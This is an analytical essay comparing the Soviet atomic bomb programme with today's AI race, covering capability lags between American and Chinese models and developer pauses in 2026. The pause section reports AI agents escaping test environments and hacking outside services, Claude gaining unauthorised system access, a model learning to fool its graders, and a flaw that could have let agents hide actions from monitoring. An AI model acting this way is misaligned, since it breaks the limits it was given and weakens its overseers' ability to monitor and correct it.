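Both Ord and Burr report that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Without it, the first Soviet test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951. American analysts did not know how much the spies had taken, but that explains at most about half of their error of nearly four years in predicting the test date.

Espionage probably saved the Soviet Union the most time in 1943, when its scientists learned from spies that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. Without the spies, they might not have learned about plutonium until August 1945. By October 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies had supplied a detailed design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of it.

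The Soviet Union also learned from what the United States published. The first edition of the official American account of the project, published in August 1945, mentioned reactor poisoning, in which by-products of the reaction slow a reactor down. The second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two sentence by sentence and realised that the problem was important. The most valuable information was that a bomb would work, and the United States could not hide that from any government after Hiroshima.

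Soviet scientists did a good deal of the work themselves. They worked out that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American programme had to learn from the British. They also correctly measured how well graphite slows neutrons, which German scientists got wrong. Once they knew that natural uranium was enough for a reactor, they almost immediately found the efficient way to arrange it. In 1951 they tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American one.

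The Soviet programme found uranium harder to get than knowledge. Its head, Igor Kurchatov, estimated that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. Adding this to the one to two years saved by espionage would be wrong, since a stolen reactor design is useless without uranium and the savings may overlap.

Even with the American design, the Soviet Union needed 46 months to test a copy. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, did not test a bomb until 1952. A country that stole the science still had to build the plants, and construction took about two-thirds of spending in the American programme, compared with 8% for scientific work.

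### Detecting the Soviet test

In 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, then head of the army, made the air force responsible for detecting foreign atomic tests. By the spring of 1949 it was regularly flying aircraft with filters that could catch radioactive dust. On 3 September, five days after the Soviet test, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked some up. It was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes.

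More flights collected samples, and British aircraft found traces north of Scotland. The navy checked rainwater in Alaska and Washington. On 9 September the CIA's director sent Truman a memo about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific. Laboratories then established that the dust came from a plutonium bomb, and meteorologists traced the air back to an explosion in late August. Truman announced the finding on 23 September, 25 days after the test. In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he said his government had always expected other nations to develop the bomb.

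Stalin had wanted to keep the test secret so that the United States would not speed up its own programme, and his fear proved correct. According to Burr, the test helped prompt *NSC 68*, which called for a huge increase in military spending. The detection system worked well, but it could only detect a bomb that had already exploded, so it gave the United States no time to act while the monopoly lasted.

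Brow treats this test as the end of the American advantage, which seems too simple. At the end of 1951, the Soviet Union had only a handful of usable bombs, while the United States had more than 400. But even one successful test had political effects. Burr writes that it made Stalin more confident, and he then backed North Korea's plan to invade the South.

### Lessons for AI

Ord thinks espionage will remain very effective. He argues that even an AI developer as secure as Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak within about two months to two years, so rivals would be close behind and the leader could not leave safety research until the end. The Soviet case supports his point about leaks better than his point about rivals, because the design leaked within months but the Soviets took nearly four more years to build the bomb.

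Ord treats the bomb as a case similar to AI but not the same, and warns against relying on a single example from a world war. Soviet spying may also have succeeded for unusual reasons, since many of the spies were communists who believed they were helping an ally. His study ends in 1945, so it covers the race to build the bomb but not the American monopoly that followed.

A trained AI model can be copied much faster than a bomb can be built. A follower that stole one could run it within days if it had enough chips. The leader could also run as many copies as its own chips allow, whereas the United States took four years to accumulate 170 bombs. If AI did provide a decisive weapon, a shortage of copies would be less likely to hold the leader back, though a shortage of drones or missiles still might.

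Because AI can help build its successor, a four-year monopoly on advanced AI could increase a country's capabilities much more than the four-year atomic monopoly did. But armed forces may not learn to use AI any faster than they learned to use the bomb. In early 1949, more than three years after Hiroshima, American bomber crews still failed a practice raid on Dayton, Ohio.

The American government owned every atomic bomb during its monopoly, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems. Selling those systems makes secrecy harder, and a company has no army to back an ultimatum. It would need a government's help, or an AI system powerful enough to make that help unnecessary.

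Finally, a bomb test has a clear result, so everyone could agree on when the monopoly began and ended. An explosion also left radioactive dust in the air that an aircraft could detect. AI capabilities, by contrast, improve gradually and vary from task to task. A leader might not know when it had gained a decisive advantage, and a follower might catch up without any single event marking the change.

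## Measured gaps between AI developers

Researchers measure the lag between two AI developers by comparing the release dates of models that score similarly on the same tests. Many of these studies compare *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, with *closed* models, which customers can use only through the developer. The best closed models are American and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between the two kinds is a rough guide to the lag between the two countries.

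### From index points to months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates how hard each test is and how capable each AI model is, so Epoch can compare models that were evaluated on different tests. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores about 158. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

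Dividing this capability gap by the leading models' rate of improvement gives the lag in time. They have gained about 15 points a year since 2024, so a gap of 8 points is 8/15 of a year, or 6.4 months. The result is sensitive to the rate used. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be 16 months.

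Epoch AI nevertheless gives the lag as four months, because it compares dates directly and makes it easy for an open-weight model to count as level with a closed one. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for errors in the scores, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag would be six months, close to the 6.4 months above.

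For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. The change since then is too small to show that the gap is growing. Epoch AI found that Chinese models alone have been further behind since 2023, by four to 14 months and an average of seven. The two averages differ partly because Meta, an American company, released some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models, including Meta's, took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

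### One model, several lags

The lag also depends on which tasks the testers choose. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is a good example because several groups tested it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

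CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the results for GLM-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a third measurement, based on a popular index by the company Artificial Analysis.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
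|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| Hacking, several tests (CAISI) | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| All subjects (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months |

AISI summarised its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than the other Chinese model AISI tested, DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its time. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind overall.

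Easy tests make followers look closer to the leader than they are. CAISI also tested Mythos Preview, a more advanced model that Anthropic had made available only to selected users. On a set of school competition mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%, so the test barely separated them. On a test of turning software faults into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. A percentage gap between two countries' models can also shrink because the tests are too easy. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that technological leads in AI don't last, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That fall is weak evidence of catching up unless the leader still had room to improve on the tests.

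Developers can also train their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs WeirdML, compared 9 tests whose questions are public with 8 whose questions are mostly private. Each time a closed model first passed a score threshold, usually a multiple of 5%, the team measured how long an open-weight model took to pass it. The lag was 4 to 6 months on the public tests and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

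Some of that difference may come from how the models are hosted during testing. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, so that the questions stay secret, and faulty hosting can lower a model's score. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and saw a similar pattern. Z.ai had said the model's coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on an unpublished software test, CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6.

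A second Chinese model caused more alarm in July 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) noted that Amodei said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on several prominent tests. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, but more than half of that index consists of short coding problems and tasks that require software tools. On Epoch's index, scaling01 gave Kimi K3 a provisional score of 155.5, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

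Amodei was talking about hacking, so Kimi K3 did not prove him wrong either. Moonshot had published no hacking results, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* describes poor results in official tests. CAISI called its own comparison preliminary because it used a single test with 41 tasks.

Other measurements from 2026 mostly fall between four and seven months. A Mozilla report cited in an opinion column in Mint put open-weight models 4.4 months behind. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a gap of 5.7 months on 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture in September, and that Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking in October.

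All these figures are calendar lags, not catch-up times. scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview. Extending the trend on Epoch's index gave March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model and almost eight months after Kimi K3 appeared. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave late December 2026, about five months after Kimi K3. This range of five to eight months is the closest available figure to a measured catch-up time, but it is probably too short, because the trend comes from years in which American companies kept producing new work to copy.

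### Changes of leader

American companies are much closer to one another. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced an analysis of how long each model had stayed at the top of the index. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, stayed there longest. From February 2024 to June 2026, the top model changed 17 times, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

Many of these changes were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February 2026, scores 156.6 in a table by Epoch AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released two weeks later, scores 157.7. Both have confidence intervals of about 155 to 165, so it's unclear which was better. Some changes also left the same company in the lead, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro in April. A company that is still testing a better model will appear to be behind until it releases that model.

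So far, no company has pulled far ahead of its American rivals, although Anthropic's pitch deck predicted that the best developers of 2025 and 2026 would. But every model to top Epoch's index since 2023 was American. A few companies have taken turns in the lead, and the rest have stayed months behind.

### How followers keep up

Followers can often reproduce an advance quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies, including DeepSeek, also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. But leaders can read published work too. DeepSeek describes many of its methods openly, which helps OpenAI as well as DeepSeek's Chinese rivals.

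People also take methods with them when they change jobs. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes American companies hiring rivals' key staff to learn how they achieved a particular result, a slow and expensive way for knowledge to spread. Between countries, hiring seems to favour the United States. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. This may be one reason why the lag is weeks between American companies but months between countries.

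Open weights mainly help trailing developers learn from one another, since the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private. Releasing weights also makes a capability permanently available to anyone, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as the time defenders have to prepare before attackers can use today's best hacking abilities without safeguards.

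Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. DeepSeek's R1 model has been a useful test case, because researchers distilled it into smaller models of different sizes and published the results. Epoch AI compared their scores on a mathematics competition for American high schools:

| Model | Billions of parameters in use at a time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (the original) | 37 | 79.8% |
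| Distilled, large | 32 | 72.6% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 | 69.7% |
| Distilled, small | 7 | 55.5% |
| Distilled, very small | 1.5 | 28.9% |

A follower can therefore get most of a skill by training on a good model's output, which is called distillation, but a much smaller model loses a lot of the skill. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) of R1's output are enough. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Epoch's author tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for part, but not all, of the leaders' roughly tenfold advantage in computing power. A follower still has to do much of the later trial-and-error training itself.

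Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its claims need support from other sources. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder reports that Kimi K3's weakness at hacking supports the accusation. Distillation could explain the weakness, since a follower cannot copy skills from a model it has no access to, but Moonshot may also have put little effort into hacking.

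Theft of a model's weights is the hardest channel to measure, because neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce it. The test results give an indirect check. If a company released a stolen copy of a leading model, the copy would match the original on every task, including secret ones. The Chinese models that AISI and CAISI tested do relatively badly on the secret tasks, so they are unlikely to be copies of current American models. The tests cannot rule out that a government is secretly running a stolen model, or that a company is privately using one to train its own models.

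Followers also do good research of their own. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says the simplest explanation for how a fairly small Chinese model could match leading public American ones is that its developer, Z.ai, is very good at its work. The first GLM model dates from 2021. Nobody has measured how much of such a company's progress would continue if it had nothing to copy, although this quantity matters most for catch-up time in Gan's model.

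### Has automated research widened the lead?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. But the company had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose that the 26% is a share of working time, that Claude does its part instantly, and that people do the rest at their old speed. The work would then take 74% as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed in this way, Claude would have to do half the work. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since experiments still have to wait for computing power.

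Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining. Epoch AI had reached a similar view in April. It called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" but expected that to change within a few years. Epoch's index has also followed a straight line since September 2024, which fits this view because a strong feedback loop should have made the line bend upwards.

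Some lags have shrunk while others have grown. AISI found that the lag on hacking had narrowed since 2025. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag across its 17 tests had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between the United States and China may be widening. None of this evidence links a change in the lag to automated research, which is only one of several possible causes. Another is that American companies have been building data centres on a scale that their Chinese rivals, short of advanced chips, cannot match.

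A widening lead would show up late in these figures, because when a leader's new model jumps ahead, the measured lag stays the same until a follower matches that model, which may take a year. Mythos Preview was such a jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about 15 hacking tests and found the model around seven months ahead of the trend. If the best open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its announcement in April 2026. It would take two or three such jumps in a row to show that the leader is accelerating.

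### What public scores leave out

Developers use their best models before anyone outside can test them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public got a related model, Fable 5, on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff had Mythos Preview. The true lag between two developers is the gap between their release dates, plus the time the leader used its model internally before release, minus the time the follower did the same. If the leader waited 15 weeks and a Chinese company waited a month, the leader would be about two and a half months further ahead than the gap between their release dates.

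Kimi K3 seemed close to the frontier in July partly for this reason. At the time, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-6. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, and Epoch AI scored it at 167, more than 11 points above scaling01's estimate for Kimi K3. At 15 points a year, that is about nine months of progress.

The public version of a model may also be weaker than the one tested. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden how well the models can write attacks. The general public cannot use those versions, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

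Computing power can matter more than several months of progress. In the hacking study described by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when its budget was 2 million tokens, and 10.5 hours when its budget was 10 million. The length of task that leading models could handle was doubling every 5.7 months, so the bigger budget had about the same effect as ten months of progress. A country with more chips can run more copies of its models and give each a bigger budget, an advantage that tests with a fixed budget do not capture.

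Cheap models help the follower. A long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although V4-Pro didn't get as far on average.

A short lag also doesn't mean that people are using the follower's models for much. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was smallest around the release of R1. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic built its business on. Those models can also do damage while they are still behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working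 attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

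## AI developers that slowed down in 2026

In Gan's model, a leader can stop whenever it chooses. Events in 2026 provide some evidence of whether real AI companies would. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also hacked four unnamed services, according to Fortune (2026). Later that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies then paused some of their *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

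### What stopped, and for how long

| Developer and date | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Rivals' releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face hack, and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
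| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | The three incidents with Claude | Several weeks for the training | GLM-5.3, then GPT-6 Astra in early September |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Release cancelled | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon |

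The August pause was partial. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. It had also promised on 7 August to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety policy required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had slowed a model because of hacking risks before. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks later.

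Anthropic had resumed most of its reinforcement learning by 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had also slowed down before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool its graders. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic had commercial reasons to do some of this, since faulty training produces worse models.

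Accounts of OpenAI's September pause differ on the cause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to agents probing government websites. OpenAI later blamed a configuration error that had let a research model reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse in safety tests.

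Rivals kept releasing models. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* mentions two Chinese models, Kimi K3, released in July, and GLM-5.3, released some weeks later. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before the pause ended (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026).

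### What the pauses cost

Nobody knows what OpenAI would have released, or when, if it had not paused. OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not say how long the delays were. The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total. A complete halt of that length would set the company back about one point on Epoch AI's index, given the recent pace of about 15 points a year. Scores for the leading models are uncertain by about five points either way, so the loss would be too small to detect from public tests.

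Twenty-five days is about an eighth of the seven months by which Chinese models have trailed on average, but about half of the roughly seven weeks that a model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index. OpenAI therefore ran a much greater risk of falling behind its American rivals than of falling behind China.

Some of the slowdown continues after training resumes. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors. If all its research carried that overhead, and research speed rose with the square root of computing power as in Gan's model, the company would work about 9% more slowly, losing more than a month of progress each year.

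The September pause also had benefits. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before resuming training. In a pilot review, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

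These cases show that a leading developer can stop important training for days or weeks and start again. They are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would pause for longer, or would pause at all if it believed it was close to a decisive advantage. A company whose agents have just hacked outsiders also has legal and political reasons to stop, whatever it thinks about the race.

### A delay without an incident

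Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is better evidence of voluntary restraint. Amodei said the company would postpone pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety and security.

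Smaller research projects continued. Pretraining may also use a smaller share of a developer's computing power than it once did. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, when later training stages would take 55%. The postponement could still delay the next model by six weeks, because those later stages need a pretrained model to work on.

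Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build its successors. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. If a company finished a new model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research about 12% of the time, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would keep it out 50% to 75% of the time. Older models would keep working in the meantime, so research would slow by less than these percentages.

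The wait is meant to slow the feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace by September, but UNN reports that a METR study in November found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If so, a developer now loses more progress with each week of delay than it did a year ago.

### A promise that depends on the lead

In February 2026, before any of these pauses, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more dangerous. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

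The old rule required the company to pause if its models became too dangerous, but the new one requires a pause only if the company is also well ahead. If two closely matched companies both followed the new rule, neither would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. American developers are often this closely matched, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest in this kind of close race.

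Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so its change of policy is strong evidence of how competition affects a company's promises. It is weaker evidence of what the company will do, because the new policy doesn't forbid a pause and Anthropic slowed parts of its work in August and November even though rivals were close behind. OpenAI's decision to slow Astra suggests that a written commitment can affect what a company does, at least when the delay is short.

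### The argument over pacing

According to IFP's summary, the employees' open letter of July 2026 claimed that AI companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that building the option to pace AI development is a good response. Asking the government for that option was a smaller step for the employees than asking their own companies to slow down immediately.

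Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually global coordination. He argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants tighter chip controls and stronger protection against theft to widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

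OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call for pacing and said that safety methods must stay ahead of capabilities. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common limit to their models' capability until they can monitor the models better. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame notes that developers use different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing this score. The second problem is serious if later training now takes most of the computing power.

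Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because companies can decide for themselves when to slow down. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). However, a company that delays a model bears the disadvantages alone, while everyone shares the benefit.

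President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because he believes the United States must keep its lead, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His former AI adviser David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But losing a month matters little if a rival that catches up still cannot dominate anyone.

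Responses in Chinese state media were hostile. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a reprint from the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who called the proposal a way to stop competitors from catching up and predicted that no company would slow down. OpenAI's second pause was under way when the article appeared, but it lasted only 11 days and followed a security failure, so it is weak evidence against his prediction. His suspicion of the motive has some basis, since Amodei openly wants a larger lead over China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fear-mongering" and called for open and inclusive AI development.

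Nobody has said how large a lead would satisfy Amodei's condition. Qian asked people in Washington and got no clear answer. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to think China is about to win, such as its electricity supply or its engineers, even while its models remain months behind. If she is right, a policy of extending the lead before slowing down may never result in a slowdown.

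In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei never explains how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and asks what a country would lead in, by how much and for how long.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow frontier AI development without losing its main advantage over China, which he considers to be computing power. He thinks this lead, about 9 to 1, matters more than the US lead of a few months in research. The slowdown he has in mind could cap the computing power used for research while people continued to use AI throughout the economy.

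He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. He thinks this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable AI, because doubling the number of experiments does not double progress. This matches the rule in Gan's model, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9. The table applies that rule to an American laboratory that cuts its research.

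| Share of its research computing power that the American laboratory uses | Computing power relative to the Chinese laboratory | Research speed relative to the Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |
| 10% | 0.35 times | 0.6 times |

The laboratory could thus divert about 70% of its research computing power to safety and security and still do research as fast as its Chinese counterpart with the remaining 29%. The square-root rule affects the laboratory's advantage at full power but not the 29% figure, because equal computing power gives equal speed under any such rule. If AI systems did most of the research, extra chips would provide more researchers as well as more experiments, and a 3.5-fold advantage in computing power might make research 2.5 times as fast. The table does not account for copying.

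Parrack also calculates how much computing power would be left for uses other than research. Suppose China has one unit and the United States has nine. If each spends half a unit on research, China has 0.5 units left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each spent half a unit, the United States would have seven left, or 14 times as much. Either way, the United States could run many more AI workers than China, though it would need enough factories, machines and institutions to make use of them.

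Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power vary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Kumari reports that the White House puts the American share of the world's total at 74%. With that share, a ratio of 9 to 1 would give China about 8% of the total, and a ratio of 16 to 1 about 5%. At the higher ratio, the US would seem to have even more room to slow down.

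Parrack's claim that pacing may not slow a company down at all is less convincing. He reasons that a steadier pace could avoid failed training runs, forced pauses and cancelled releases, which have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. The two training pauses took about 25 days, or 7% of a year. A company that halved its research computing power would slow down by about 29% under the square-root rule. Avoiding setbacks like OpenAI's could make up for the time lost to mild pacing, but probably not to a cut that large unless the other setbacks took several months.

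He considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its computing power while American companies remain divided. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China doesn't need to match the American total if it can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. This weakens Parrack's argument considerably. If the Chinese laboratory in his comparison has a third of China's computing power, the American laboratory has only about 1.2 times China's total, so pooling would remove nearly all of the American laboratory's advantage. Pooling would also leave China with almost no computing power to run AI elsewhere, and the United States could respond by combining two or three of its own laboratories. The reply to this objection therefore depends on whether the American government would make rival companies work together.

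The second objection is that export controls might fail. If Chinese laboratories doubled their computing power and American laboratories did not, the American advantage would fall from 3.5-fold to 1.75-fold, and an American laboratory would need 57% of its research computing power to keep up. If Chinese computing power grew 3.5-fold, the advantage would be gone. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects Chinese chipmakers to remain behind in 2027 and 2028, because only one company, in the Netherlands, has ever made the most advanced chipmaking machines. Smuggled and rented chips are therefore the more immediate danger.

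The American government tightened its chip export rules in November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that chips rented abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its best models. The president of the Chinese company Tencent has already warned of slower training, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. But ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group judges that the most likely outcome lies somewhere between strict enforcement and trading the controls away in a deal with China.

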